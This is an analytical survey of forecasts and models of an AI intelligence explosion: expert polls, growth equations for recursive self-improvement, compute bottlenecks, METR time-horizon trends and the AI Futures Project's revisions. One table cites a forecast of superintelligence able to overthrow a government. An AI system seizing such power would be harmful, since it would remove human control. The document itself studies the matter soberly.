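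The superforecasters' 2047 matches the 2023 AI Impacts figure only by coincidence. The AI Impacts question covers physical work and cost, which the panel's question leaves out. The panel's question sets a higher standard of skill and requires agreement that it has been met. If experts take several years to agree, the forecast date will be several years after the event.

The panel's forecast for a nearer milestone helps to explain these late dates. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that an AI can complete at a given success rate. This length, called the time horizon, is the time the task takes a skilled person. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a person eight hours or more.

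| | Expected 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 50% year for eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. To reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, it would have to double about every seven months. At that pace, it would pass eight hours in the autumn of 2027, but the median expert said 2030. Together, the experts' two answers imply that progress will slow sharply after 2026, while the superforecasters' answers imply a much smaller slowdown. An expert who expects progress on software tasks to slow that soon has reason to expect AI to take decades to master every non-physical occupation.

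*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that, in an earlier round, the panel's median expert thought AI's effect on society by 2040 would be comparable to that of a "technology of the century". Portfolio reports that the public predicted less progress than the experts did on 71% of the questions. For example, the median expert thought generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the median member of the public said 10%. But the median expert expected far less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do.

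Toby Walsh's 2017 survey had found the opposite. Its 548 non-experts gave 2039 as their 50% year, 22 years earlier than the AI experts did. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the surveys asked about different things and may have reached very different sections of the public. But they make it hard to say in general whether expertise makes people expect AI sooner or later.

### The Cybernews poll

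Cybernews, a cybersecurity news site, polled 103 researchers online from 1 to 9 October 2026. All had written or contributed to papers on AI or machine learning, including preprints that had not been peer-reviewed. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a report on the Romanian technology site Playtech, gives the definitions and many of the figures.

The poll is unusual because it asked directly about recursive self-improvement. The definition describes an AI system that helps to create a better version of itself, which can then continue the process with little human intervention. The answers were:

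- 26.2% thought that this capability already exists.
- 21.4% expected it within two years.
- 35% expected it in three to 25 years.
- 2.9% said it would never happen.

That is 27, 22, 36 and three people. The other 15 presumably expected a wait of more than 25 years or gave no date. If all 15 expected a longer wait, the median is the 52nd of 103 answers, the third earliest in the group that said three to 25 years. If none gave a date, the median is the middle of 88 answers and falls within the next two years. Either way, the typical respondent probably expected self-improving AI by about 2030.

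This is not a forecast of an intelligence explosion by 2030. The definition requires a loop but no particular speed, and "helps to create" could cover AI that writes much of the code for its successor while people still choose the research. The respondents' views on superintelligence confirm that many had something modest in mind. The poll defined superintelligence much as Bostrom does, and only 5.9%, or six people, thought it exists. At least 20 of the 27 who believed AI can already improve itself therefore didn't think the process had yet produced superintelligence.

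Another 20.6% expected superintelligence in six to ten years, and 12.7% thought it might take more than 25 years. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, a French account of the poll, reports that 69.6% thought superintelligence would need a scientific breakthrough.

The respondents expected AGI much sooner than the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys expected human-level AI. About two thirds of the 103 respondents said that AGI already exists (22.3%) or expected it within two years (24.3%) or in three to five years (19.4%). Only 3.9% thought it impossible. Here, too, the definition was less demanding than the one AI Impacts used, since AGI had to perform a wide range of intellectual tasks as well as a well-trained person, rather than every task at a lower cost. The poll also came almost two years after the latest AI Impacts survey. It is impossible to tell how much of the difference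 comes from the wording, the progress in AI over those two years, or the choice of respondents.

That choice is the poll's main weakness. An online poll by a news outlet attracts people who want to comment on the subject, and there is no reason to think its 103 respondents represent the many thousands of people who publish on AI. Of the respondents, 43.7% were in Europe, 26.2% in Asia and 21.4% in North America, where several of the leading AI companies are based. Even if the sample had been random, the 26.2% who said that AI can already improve itself could correspond to anywhere from about 18% to 35% of researchers. The respondents also answered within weeks of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, publicly resigning and warning that AI could wipe out humanity before the end of the decade. The publicity may have affected both who took part and what they said.

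## How soon after human-level AI would an explosion come?

Most experts who have answered this question don't expect an explosion straight after human-level AI. In a poll from 2012–13, the median respondent gave superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving within two years of human-level AI and a 75% chance of arriving within thirty. Mathematical models allow for a much faster transition. In one from September 2026, AI progress reaches ten times its present speed about 17 months after AI systems take over all AI research, but only if the returns to research effort, r, are above 1. Current estimates don't rule out a value below 1, at which progress would fade.

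### The poll of 2012–13

Müller and Bostrom emailed a short online form to about 549 people in four groups and received 170 replies (31%). They asked when machines would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", assuming no major disruption to science. They avoided words such as "singularity", which might have associated the form with one camp. Respondents then estimated how likely it was that, assuming such machines would exist at some point, machines would greatly outperform every human in most professions within two years of that point, and within thirty.

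| Group | Replies | 10%, 50% and 90% years for human-level AI | Superintelligence within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023, 2048, 2080 | 10% | 60% |
| Participants in two AGI conferences in 2012 | 72 of 111 | 2022, 2040, 2065 | 15% | 90% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2020, 2050, 2093 | 5% | 55% |
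| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024, 2050, 2070 | 5% | 50% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022, 2040, 2075 | 10% | 75% |

The figures are medians, and the overall ones lean towards the views of the AGI researchers, who supplied 42% of the replies and had chosen to work on general AI. The Greek researchers and the most-cited authors, who mostly did ordinary technical work, put the chance of superintelligence within thirty years of human-level AI at roughly 50%.

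These answers don't suggest that the typical respondent expected a sudden leap. Someone convinced by Good's argument would have put far more of the probability into the first few years. Suppose that superintelligence, if it hasn't already arrived, has the same chance of arriving in each year after human-level AI. A 10% chance within two years then means about 5% a year and 79% within thirty years, close to the 75% that respondents gave. The same calculation gives 91% for the AGI researchers, who said 90%, and 54% for the Greek researchers and the most-cited authors, who said 55% and 50%. Only the answers from the philosophy conference don't fit. With a constant yearly chance, superintelligence reaches even odds about 13 years after human-level AI for the whole sample and 27 years after it for the most-cited authors.

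Some respondents did expect a leap. The mean probability given for one within two years was 19%, almost twice the median, so a minority must have given much higher odds.

A 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040 and a 75% chance of superintelligence within thirty years of it guarantee only a 37.5% chance of superintelligence by 2070. The true figure would be higher, because human-level AI could arrive after 2040 and lead to superintelligence quickly, but the poll doesn't show how much higher. Its answers therefore don't support the conclusion that the experts expected superintelligence by 2070. The medians for human-level AI exclude anyone who ticked "never", as 28 people did for the 90% year. Thirty years is also long enough for steady progress to produce superintelligence without an explosion.

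The people who didn't reply may have been more sceptical than those who did. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at the 2011 conference, answered that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 randomly chosen non-respondents for answers and got three. Those three didn't tend towards later dates, but three answers are far too few to show whether non-respondents were more sceptical overall.

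### What published researchers think of the argument

AI Impacts has asked published AI researchers how likely the explosion argument is to be broadly correct. Its surveys described the argument as saying that if AI systems did nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. In 2016, 51% of respondents gave the argument about an even chance or better, as did 54% in 2022 and again a majority in 2023. Opinion on the argument therefore seems to have stayed close to evenly divided while the forecast date for human-level AI moved 13 years earlier.

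The argument states only what the feedback *could* do, so people can agree with it without expecting an explosion. Respondents were more cautious when AI Impacts asked for probabilities. In both 2016 and 2022, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, within two years of human-level AI. The median chance that machines would by then be vastly better than people at all professions was 10%, as in Müller and Bostrom's poll. For thirty years after human-level AI, the 2022 medians were 80% for the speed-up and 60% for the vastly better machines.

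### Twenty-five interviews

Surveys of this kind don't record why researchers believe or doubt the argument. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers to interviews and spoke to the 25 who accepted for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven were authors of relevant papers and eight came from workshops at machine learning conferences. The other ten came through recommendations and contacts made at a training programme for AI safety research, which probably tilted the group towards people who take an explosion seriously. Eleven worked or had worked at a leading AI company, nine were at universities, and five were elsewhere.

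Almost all participants accepted that AI could come to improve itself. One passage in the paper reports that all but one acknowledged this possibility, while another reports that two clearly dismissed it. Yet 16 transcripts contain technical doubts about explosive growth, so at least 14 participants thought self-improvement was possible but had reservations about where it would lead.

Limits on computing power came up in 11 interviews and limits on data in five. Fifteen participants distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. A PhD student argued that even experts with decades of experience cannot reliably recognise a groundbreaking idea beforehand, and that AI models learn what is typical in their data, while the valuable ideas are rare exceptions. If that is right, AI systems could write all the code and run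 all the experiments, but progress would still depend on people to choose what to try.

A researcher at an AI company argued that there was a threshold: once a model could judge and rank its own answers, human time would no longer limit progress. Another AI company researcher expected no such threshold and thought the change would be gradual and visible.

Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through step-by-step improvement, while university researchers more often expected major obstacles. One company researcher explained the difference by saying that people inside the companies had seen earlier objections proved false. Some academics said their colleagues treat scepticism as a sign of competence, and that talk of an explosion can earn a researcher a reputation as "a bit of a crackpot". Sceptics replied that the companies have investors to impress, and some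 company researchers acknowledged that believers tend to join the companies in the first place. Both groups might therefore be biased, but this doesn't help to decide which is right.

Field coded the themes without a second coder, and the AI model Claude sorted the transcripts into the categories for the paper's charts, so a count such as 16 could easily be off by a few. The interviews produced no distribution of dates or durations. They are mainly useful here for identifying the obstacles that a model of the explosion has to include.

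### The feedback loop as an equation

Chan and colleagues model the loop with an equation that economists use for innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software, for example how much a system can do with a given amount of computing. E is the effective amount of research labour, and dA/dt is how fast software quality improves. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is lower, the speed less than doubles because they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves.

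Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, A^(−β) × E^λ. Doubling the labour multiplies this rate by 2^λ, while doubling software quality divides the rate by 2^β.

As long as people do the research, E can grow only as fast as companies hire. Once AI systems do all of it, E grows with A. If software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many automated researchers on the same chips. E is then proportional to A, and the growth rate becomes a constant times A^(λ−β). Each doubling of quality now has two effects, a larger workforce and harder problems, and the outcome depends on which is stronger. The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to research effort:

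- If r is above 1, every doubling comes faster than the one before.
- If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time.
- If r is below 1, every doubling takes longer than the one before.

E is exactly proportional to A only for efficiency gains, which allow more copies of the same system to run. When software instead makes each system more capable, modelers have to decide how many ordinary researchers a more capable system is worth. Chan and colleagues assume that this number is also proportional to A, but call the assumption "potentially questionable".

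### Tenfold speed in 17 months

In their example, Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which are averages of estimates from three areas of AI. This makes r about 1.39 and λ − β equal to 0.39. Each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly as long as software improvements currently take to double the efficiency of AI training.

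| Doublings completed | Software quality | Length of the latest doubling | Time since full automation | Pace compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 1.3 times |
| 3 | 8 times | 2.6 months | 10.5 months | 2.3 times |
| 6 | 64 times | 1.1 months | 15.1 months | 5.1 times |
| 9 | 512 times | 0.5 months | 17.2 months | 11 times |

The pace of progress exceeds ten times its starting value during the ninth doubling. A year of progress at today's rate would then take about five weeks, which meets the paper's definition of an intelligence explosion.

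The example is cautious in one respect, because it assumes that research would start at today's pace even after machines took it over. The same authors calculate that OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens (the small pieces of text that language models read and write) a day. An AI system uses about 500,000 tokens on a research task lasting up to a working day. That would be enough for 20 million automated researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for error, provided that expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's. If such a workforce tripled the pace at the outset, the nine doublings would take about six months.

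When r is below 1, progress slows and there is no explosion, even if AI systems do all the research. If β stays at 1.01 but λ falls to 0.62, r is 0.61 and λ − β is −0.39. Each doubling then takes 1.31 times as long as the last, and the first three take 4.5, 5.9 and 7.7 months. The ninth takes more than three years, and all nine take over twelve. By the end, progress has slowed to about an eleventh of its starting pace.

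Progress could still speed up briefly. If automation initially tripled the pace, the first four doublings would take about nine months instead of 18. By then, the research would have become hard enough to slow progress back to today's pace.

### How well do researchers know r?

The estimates of λ and β come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), which Ho and Whitfill wrote for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. They compared growth in research effort with improvement in software for computer vision, language models, and reinforcement learning (where a system learns by trial and error). They measured effort mainly by counting published papers. If software improved fourfold when effort doubled, r would be 2.

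Their central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9, all above 1, the threshold for explosive progress. The 90% credible intervals, which should contain the true value with 90% probability given the data and the model, are much wider: 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last interval, for language models, excludes values below 1, at which progress would fade.

Those intervals don't account for possible errors in the measurements. Counting papers on language models misses ideas from elsewhere, such as a technique from computer vision for connecting the layers of a neural network. Chan and colleagues add that computing power grew rapidly over the same years, so some of the progress credited to better ideas may have come from more computing, which would make r look too high. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's main training, which would make r look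 too low.

Ho and Whitfill also tried a second method for language models, based on OpenAI's growth from 2022 to 2025. If software has improved at a steady rate, r equals the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research inputs. They estimated the growth rate of software quality at 1.1. For inputs, they combined computing, growing at 1.3, with staff, growing at 0.85, and gave computing two thirds of the weight. This puts input growth at about 1.15 and r at roughly 0.96. A small change in any of these figures would be enough to put r above 1.

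The worked example's λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers raises the pace 2.6 times, as though they never got in each other's way. Ho and Whitfill call estimates of λ above 1 unrealistic, but hope that the ratio r is still about right. Even if it is, r determines only whether progress would accelerate. The 17-month estimate doesn't follow from it, because the speed of the explosion depends on the difference λ − β. Holding r at 1.39 but lowering λ to 1 lengthens the time to a tenfold pace to about 23 months, and lowering λ to 0.5 lengthens it to about 44 months.

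They think better statistics on old data won't settle the question. They recommend experiments, such as giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much each team discovers.

### Computing power

The equation also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments. A million automated researchers may have to wait for chips to test their ideas on.

How much this matters depends on whether clever researchers can make do with fewer or smaller experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). When σ is above 1, extra labour can make up for scarce computing. When it is close to 0, research needs the two in nearly fixed proportions, as a haulage firm needs lorries and drivers, and more labour alone achieves almost nothing.

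In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power, for leading AI companies and got opposite results from two models. In their baseline model, labour and computing substitute for each other easily, and an explosion is plausible. Their other model assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest AI systems. There, σ is about 0, and better researchers can't set off an explosion without more chips. More efficient software doesn't remove this limit by itself, because it also increases the effective size of the largest training runs, and experiments have to grow to match.

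Chan and colleagues think it is unclear which model is more accurate. Small experiments may be poor evidence of what works at the largest scale, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small systems, and automated researchers might learn to extrapolate better.

Between these extremes, a shortage of computing would limit the speed-up without preventing it. A forum post with a very similar title, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, uses a formula in which σ is about 0.83 and finds that even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30 times. If labour and computing have equal weight, the maximum speed-up is 2^(σ/(1−σ)), which is about 30 for the post's value, 2 if σ is 0.5, and 1, or no speed-up, if σ is 0. At 30 times the pace, a year's progress would still take only 12 days, but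 that pace wouldn't last because a workforce of fixed effective size would find each further improvement harder.

A milder assumption is enough to reverse the worked example. Suppose that extra labour always helps, but that computing accounts for two thirds of research input, as Ho and Whitfill estimate. Their three central estimates of r, all above 1, then shrink to a third, between 0.4 and 0.6, which is too low for an explosion. The upper end of the interval for language models would still be about 1.07, so this correction doesn't quite rule one out.

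### Tasks that only people can do

The equation assumes full automation, and AI companies may spend years just short of it. If AI systems did 95% of the work instantly and people had to do the remaining 5% at their usual speed, research would go at most 20 times faster. With 10% left to people, the limit would be 10 times. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Cunningham and colleagues, similarly argues that each additional AI agent adds less than the one before when human labour doesn't grow too.

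These limits rise as the human share shrinks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models better software as both getting more research out of each unit of computing and reducing the share of tasks that only people can do. With efficiency gains alone, those human tasks eventually hold up the research. If greater capability cut the human share from 10% to 1%, the limit in the simple calculation above would rise from ten times to a hundred times.

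Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research overcomes such bottlenecks, but they note that nobody has data on which tasks will take longest to automate. The interviews suggest that choosing what to investigate is likely to be one of them. If people still have to do that, AI could reach human-level performance at coding and experiments well before an explosion.

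### Long training runs

By the end of the worked example, software quality doubles in two weeks. But training a leading AI model can currently take three months or more, and the automated researchers don't improve until a new model is ready.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) focuses on this delay. Ord, an Oxford philosopher, points out that equations like the one above treat feedback as continuous, whereas AI improves in steps. He calls the time it takes to complete one feedback loop the generation time. It might be seconds for changes to the software around a model, months for training a new model, and decades for inventing a new way to make chips. He expects the shortest loops to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes.

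An old example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff shows why the generation time matters. Suppose that AI systems design computers, and each new generation of computers doubles the systems' thinking speed. If the first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Now suppose that no generation can take less than three months. The fourth doubling reaches that limit and ends after three years and nine months. From then on, growth continues at an extremely high but constant rate, with computers getting 16 times faster every year.

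If the worked example includes a similar delay, so that improvements reach the automated researchers only every three months, and λ and β stay the same, the pace of progress takes roughly three years to increase tenfold. That is about twice as long as before. Progress still accelerates because each generation brings a bigger improvement than the last in the same amount of time. Companies might shorten the delay by making training more efficient or by repeatedly upgrading one model instead of training a new one from scratch.

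Ord thinks an explosion might well go through phases. Humans would drive progress at first, and it would grow at a steady rate. The growth rate would then climb as AI systems took over the research and shortened the time between AI generations. Once that time couldn't shrink any further, growth would settle at a much higher steady rate, then level off as software approached some limit.

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden's overall judgement is that there is about a 60% chance that better software would squeeze more than three years of AI progress into less than one. The paper's announcement, which has the same title, adds about a 20% chance of squeezing more than ten years into less than one. They therefore think progress would probably be slower than the tenfold pace of the worked example. Both estimates start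 from the point when AI systems have fully automated AI research, so they don't include the chance that this never happens.

### Why the model ends in infinity

If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 76% as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 4.5/(1 − 0.76) months, or about 19. In the model, software quality therefore becomes infinite at that point, less than two months after the pace of doubling has increased tenfold.

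This result comes from the equation and is not a forecast. The equation puts no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, so unlimited labour produces unlimited progress. Ho and Whitfill object that no number of brilliant researchers could finish everything in five minutes, since they would still have to wait for experiments, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Economists also developed the equation for research that grows by a few percent a year, and nobody has tested it at speeds close to those of an explosion. Eventually r has to fall below 1, because there are physical limits to what a given amount of computing can do.

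Ord shows that the infinite end point also requires generation times that shrink rapidly towards zero. If generation times have a minimum above zero, quality stays finite at every date, however much each generation improves. He also warns that some measures can become infinite without the system becoming infinitely intelligent. For example, the average time a system works before making a mistake becomes infinite when it stops making mistakes.

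A growth curve that wrongly predicts infinity at its end point can still be accurate before then. Von Foerster's formula, for example, predicted world population well for three decades before it failed. Chan and colleagues define an explosion as years of progress in months, so a constant tenfold speed-up would be enough, even if growth never approached infinity.

It is harder to know when the model stops applying. Ord shows that measurements over a limited period can't establish whether growth will run away, because that depends on returns at levels of quality no one has reached. Even if we could measure r precisely today, we wouldn't know whether it would stay above 1 for two doublings or twenty.

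### A duration without a starting date

The 17 months begin when AI systems do all AI research, and the equation doesn't predict when that will happen. If the example's values held, progress would reach ten times its present pace in mid-2030 if that happened at the start of 2029, or in mid-2061 if it happened at the start of 2060. Chan and colleagues cite a tentative extrapolation in which AI completes research projects lasting months by mid-2028, which is still some way from doing all the research. They judge that the gains from automation haven't yet reached the level that would trigger an explosion, though the newest systems are probably getting close.

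The surveys instead count from human-level AI, which could arrive years after AI systems take over AI research. A forecaster who adds 17 months to a survey's date for human-level AI may therefore be counting from too late a date.

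## Why do some forecasters expect it before 2030?

Some forecasters expect an intelligence explosion before 2030, mainly because the length of task that AI systems can complete has doubled every few months and because AI already seems to speed up research at one or more of the companies that build it. The evidence for this speed-up became much stronger in November 2026, when METR, the organisation that measures these task lengths, published an assessment of Anthropic's internal data. Several well-known forecasters then moved their dates earlier, some to 2027.

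The AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the most detailed of the new forecasts five days after METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write that they all now expect AI to become able to take over AI research in 2027. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training method that made ChatGPT possible and later led safety work at the US government's main AI agency, gave three lectures that month. Christiano and Wiblin (2026) reproduce them in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) summarises an interview in which Christiano discussed his odds.

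The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap* gives Patel's own date. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports a target OpenAI has set for itself.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Date | Stated confidence | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | A superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | "Likely" | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
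| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can automate all white-collar work | Before 2028 | 35% to 65% | Presumably the same |
| Christiano | Superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow a government | Within a year of November 2026 | 1 in 3 | No slowing down |
| Mowshowitz | A superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | Under 50%, but not far under | None stated |
| Mowshowitz | Something close to one | By the end of 2028 | Would be surprised otherwise | Nobody acts to slow AI down |
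| Chan and colleagues | AI that completes research projects lasting months | Mid-2028 | "Tentative" | The trend since 2024 continues |
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 | A target, not a forecast | None stated |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030 | None stated | None stated |

A superhuman AI researcher could start an intelligence explosion, whereas the superintelligence in Christiano's forecast would probably result from one. His one-in-three estimate is therefore bolder than it looks next to the other forecasts. It is also not a median, and his 50% date would fall in the summer of 2028 if the chance stayed at one in three for every further year.

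### From hours to months

Most AI tests are useful for only a few years, because models soon score close to 100% and researchers have to write a harder test with a different scale. METR's time horizon avoids this by measuring every task by how long it takes a person. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR combined three sets of tasks. The easiest are single steps of software work that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, and the hardest include research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.

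A model's time horizon depends heavily on the required success rate. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, the model had a time horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at a 50% success rate, but only 27 minutes at 80%. METR's uncertainty range for the 50% figure extended beyond 20 hours, which METR attributed to having too few test results.

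Chan and colleagues derive their mid-2028 date in a note to their paper by extending the recent trend in time horizons. The horizons at first doubled about every seven months, but have doubled about every three months since 2024.

The calculation is easy to repeat. Three months of full-time work is about 500 hours. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and its 50% time horizon would have to grow about 100 times to reach 500 hours, which takes 6.7 doublings. Its 80% time horizon would have to grow about 1,100 times, which takes 10.1 doublings. The dates then depend on the doubling time:

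| Doubling time | Three-month tasks, 50% success | Three-month tasks, 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | July 2027 | June 2028 |
| 4 months | February 2028 | April 2029 |
| 7 months | October 2029 | October 2031 |

The mid-2028 date assumes that the time horizon doubles every three months and that the system succeeds 80% of the time. With a 50% success rate, the same trend gives a date almost a year earlier. If the time horizon doubled every seven months, as in the original trend, the 50% date would be more than two years later and the 80% date more than three years later. An error in the starting point matters much less, since halving the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 would delay either date by only one doubling time.

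This sensitivity also explains why METR's earlier wording was much less urgent. In an earlier pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, METR wrote that AI agents might match human researchers on months-long projects "in under a decade" if trends held.

Progress in 2026 seems closer to the fast end of the table. The record 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours in April, when the Forecasting Research Institute opened its survey. It had grown from 27 minutes in five months, doubling about every three months, but the comparison is rough because METR changed its set of tasks in between. Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of four measures, including METR's 50% time horizon. The best explanation was a switch to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer and improved two to three times as fast as other models. But several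 different curves fitted each measure well, and Epoch AI concluded it could not pin down a growth rate.

It is harder to say what a time horizon of several months would mean. METR's tasks have clear goals and results that a program or a person can check, whereas much of AI research consists of deciding which goal to pursue. Second Thoughts argued in 2025 that METR's study revealed little about when AI could replace most workers, and that it was if anything evidence against the most aggressive forecasts of the time. The AI Futures Project, which used time horizons as its main evidence until August 2026, now shares part of this worry. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) call it a "huge" weakness that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to fully automated coding, or whether any finite one does.

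### From automated coder to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project's model passes through four milestones:

1. An automated coder exists when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.
2. A superhuman AI researcher exists when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world working without AI.
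3. Top-expert-dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work.
4. Superintelligence, in much the same sense as Bostrom's, comes last.

The first two definitions compare what AI is worth with what people are worth, and both can be met while people are still useful. A company could pass the second milestone and still do its best work with a team of people and AI. In that case, the growth model's timeline would not have started, because it begins at full automation.

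The model tracks "effective compute", the computing power that goes into AI, adjusted for how well the software uses it. Its estimate of how much effective compute an automated coder needs was originally based on time horizons. In the model, partial automation speeds up research, so the automated coder arrives sooner.

Once machines write all the code, progress depends mostly on what researchers call taste, the ability to choose ideas and experiments that turn out to be worthwhile. AI becomes a superhuman researcher when its taste catches up too. The feedback loop then leads to the later milestones.

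By August 2026, the group preferred to estimate the first step from "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. The method extrapolates growth in the extra speed, which is the uplift minus one. An increase in uplift from 1.5 to 2 is therefore one doubling (0.5 to 1), and an increase from 2 to 3 is another (1 to 2). This measures the use of AI in real work and avoids having to interpret very long time horizons, but it requires honest and accurate estimates of how much AI helps. A third method uses the companies' revenue.

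### Three revisions in a year

The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025 in which AI agents automate coding and AI research by 2027 and superintelligence follows within the year. The group's own expectations were already slightly later. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the group was working on the scenario. They kept the story in 2027 because he still considered it the single most likely year.

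| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 | |
| Around the end of 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Earlier by a similar amount |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before full automation. Kokotajlo wrote that things seemed to be going "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario". The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported a delay of about three years, with superintelligence forecast for 2034.

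The Guardian, The Washington Post and The Independent exaggerated how much the authors' forecasts had changed. They compared the old most likely year with the new medians, according to Longterm Wiki's summary of a correction the group issued. That comparison would have shown a one-year delay even if Kokotajlo had not changed his forecast at all.

The dates then moved earlier again. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that coding agents had improved faster than they expected. Kokotajlo had shortened his estimate of the doubling time of time horizons from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland had shortened his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo had also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes about 1.6 doublings, or roughly six months at his new doubling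 time, so a sizeable part of the total shift of about a year and a half came from his judgement of one model rather than from the trend.

The August update changed little, but the November one moved Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher about three years earlier. It also reversed the group's reasoning from the previous December, when the group pushed its dates back because it expected only a modest speed-up before full automation. METR now reported a large speed-up.

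Kokotajlo and Lifland's comparisons of actual progress with their scenario, *AI 2027*, have swung in the same way. In January 2026 Kokotajlo judged that the world was behind the scenario. In November Lifland and colleagues calculated that, if METR was right, AI was already speeding up research as much as it did five months later in the scenario. They count this as a failure of their newer model. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version, which used Kokotajlo's assumptions, had produced a probability below 4% for such a speed-up by November.

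### What METR found at Anthropic

Four METR researchers, Tom Cunningham, Nate Rush, Parker Whitfill and Hjalmar Wijk, wrote the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The researchers saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, and internal surveys, and they interviewed about 15 key staff.

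*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's main conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. The estimate covers "well-specified tasks", in which it is clear what counts as success.

The clearest quantitative evidence for an early date comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one scale. The company's models gained points 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), making about two years of progress at the old rate in one year.

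METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October 2026, though other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Staff mostly used AI as an assistant, but METR saw "some signs" that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the conclusions. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he added that METR did not think AI could yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

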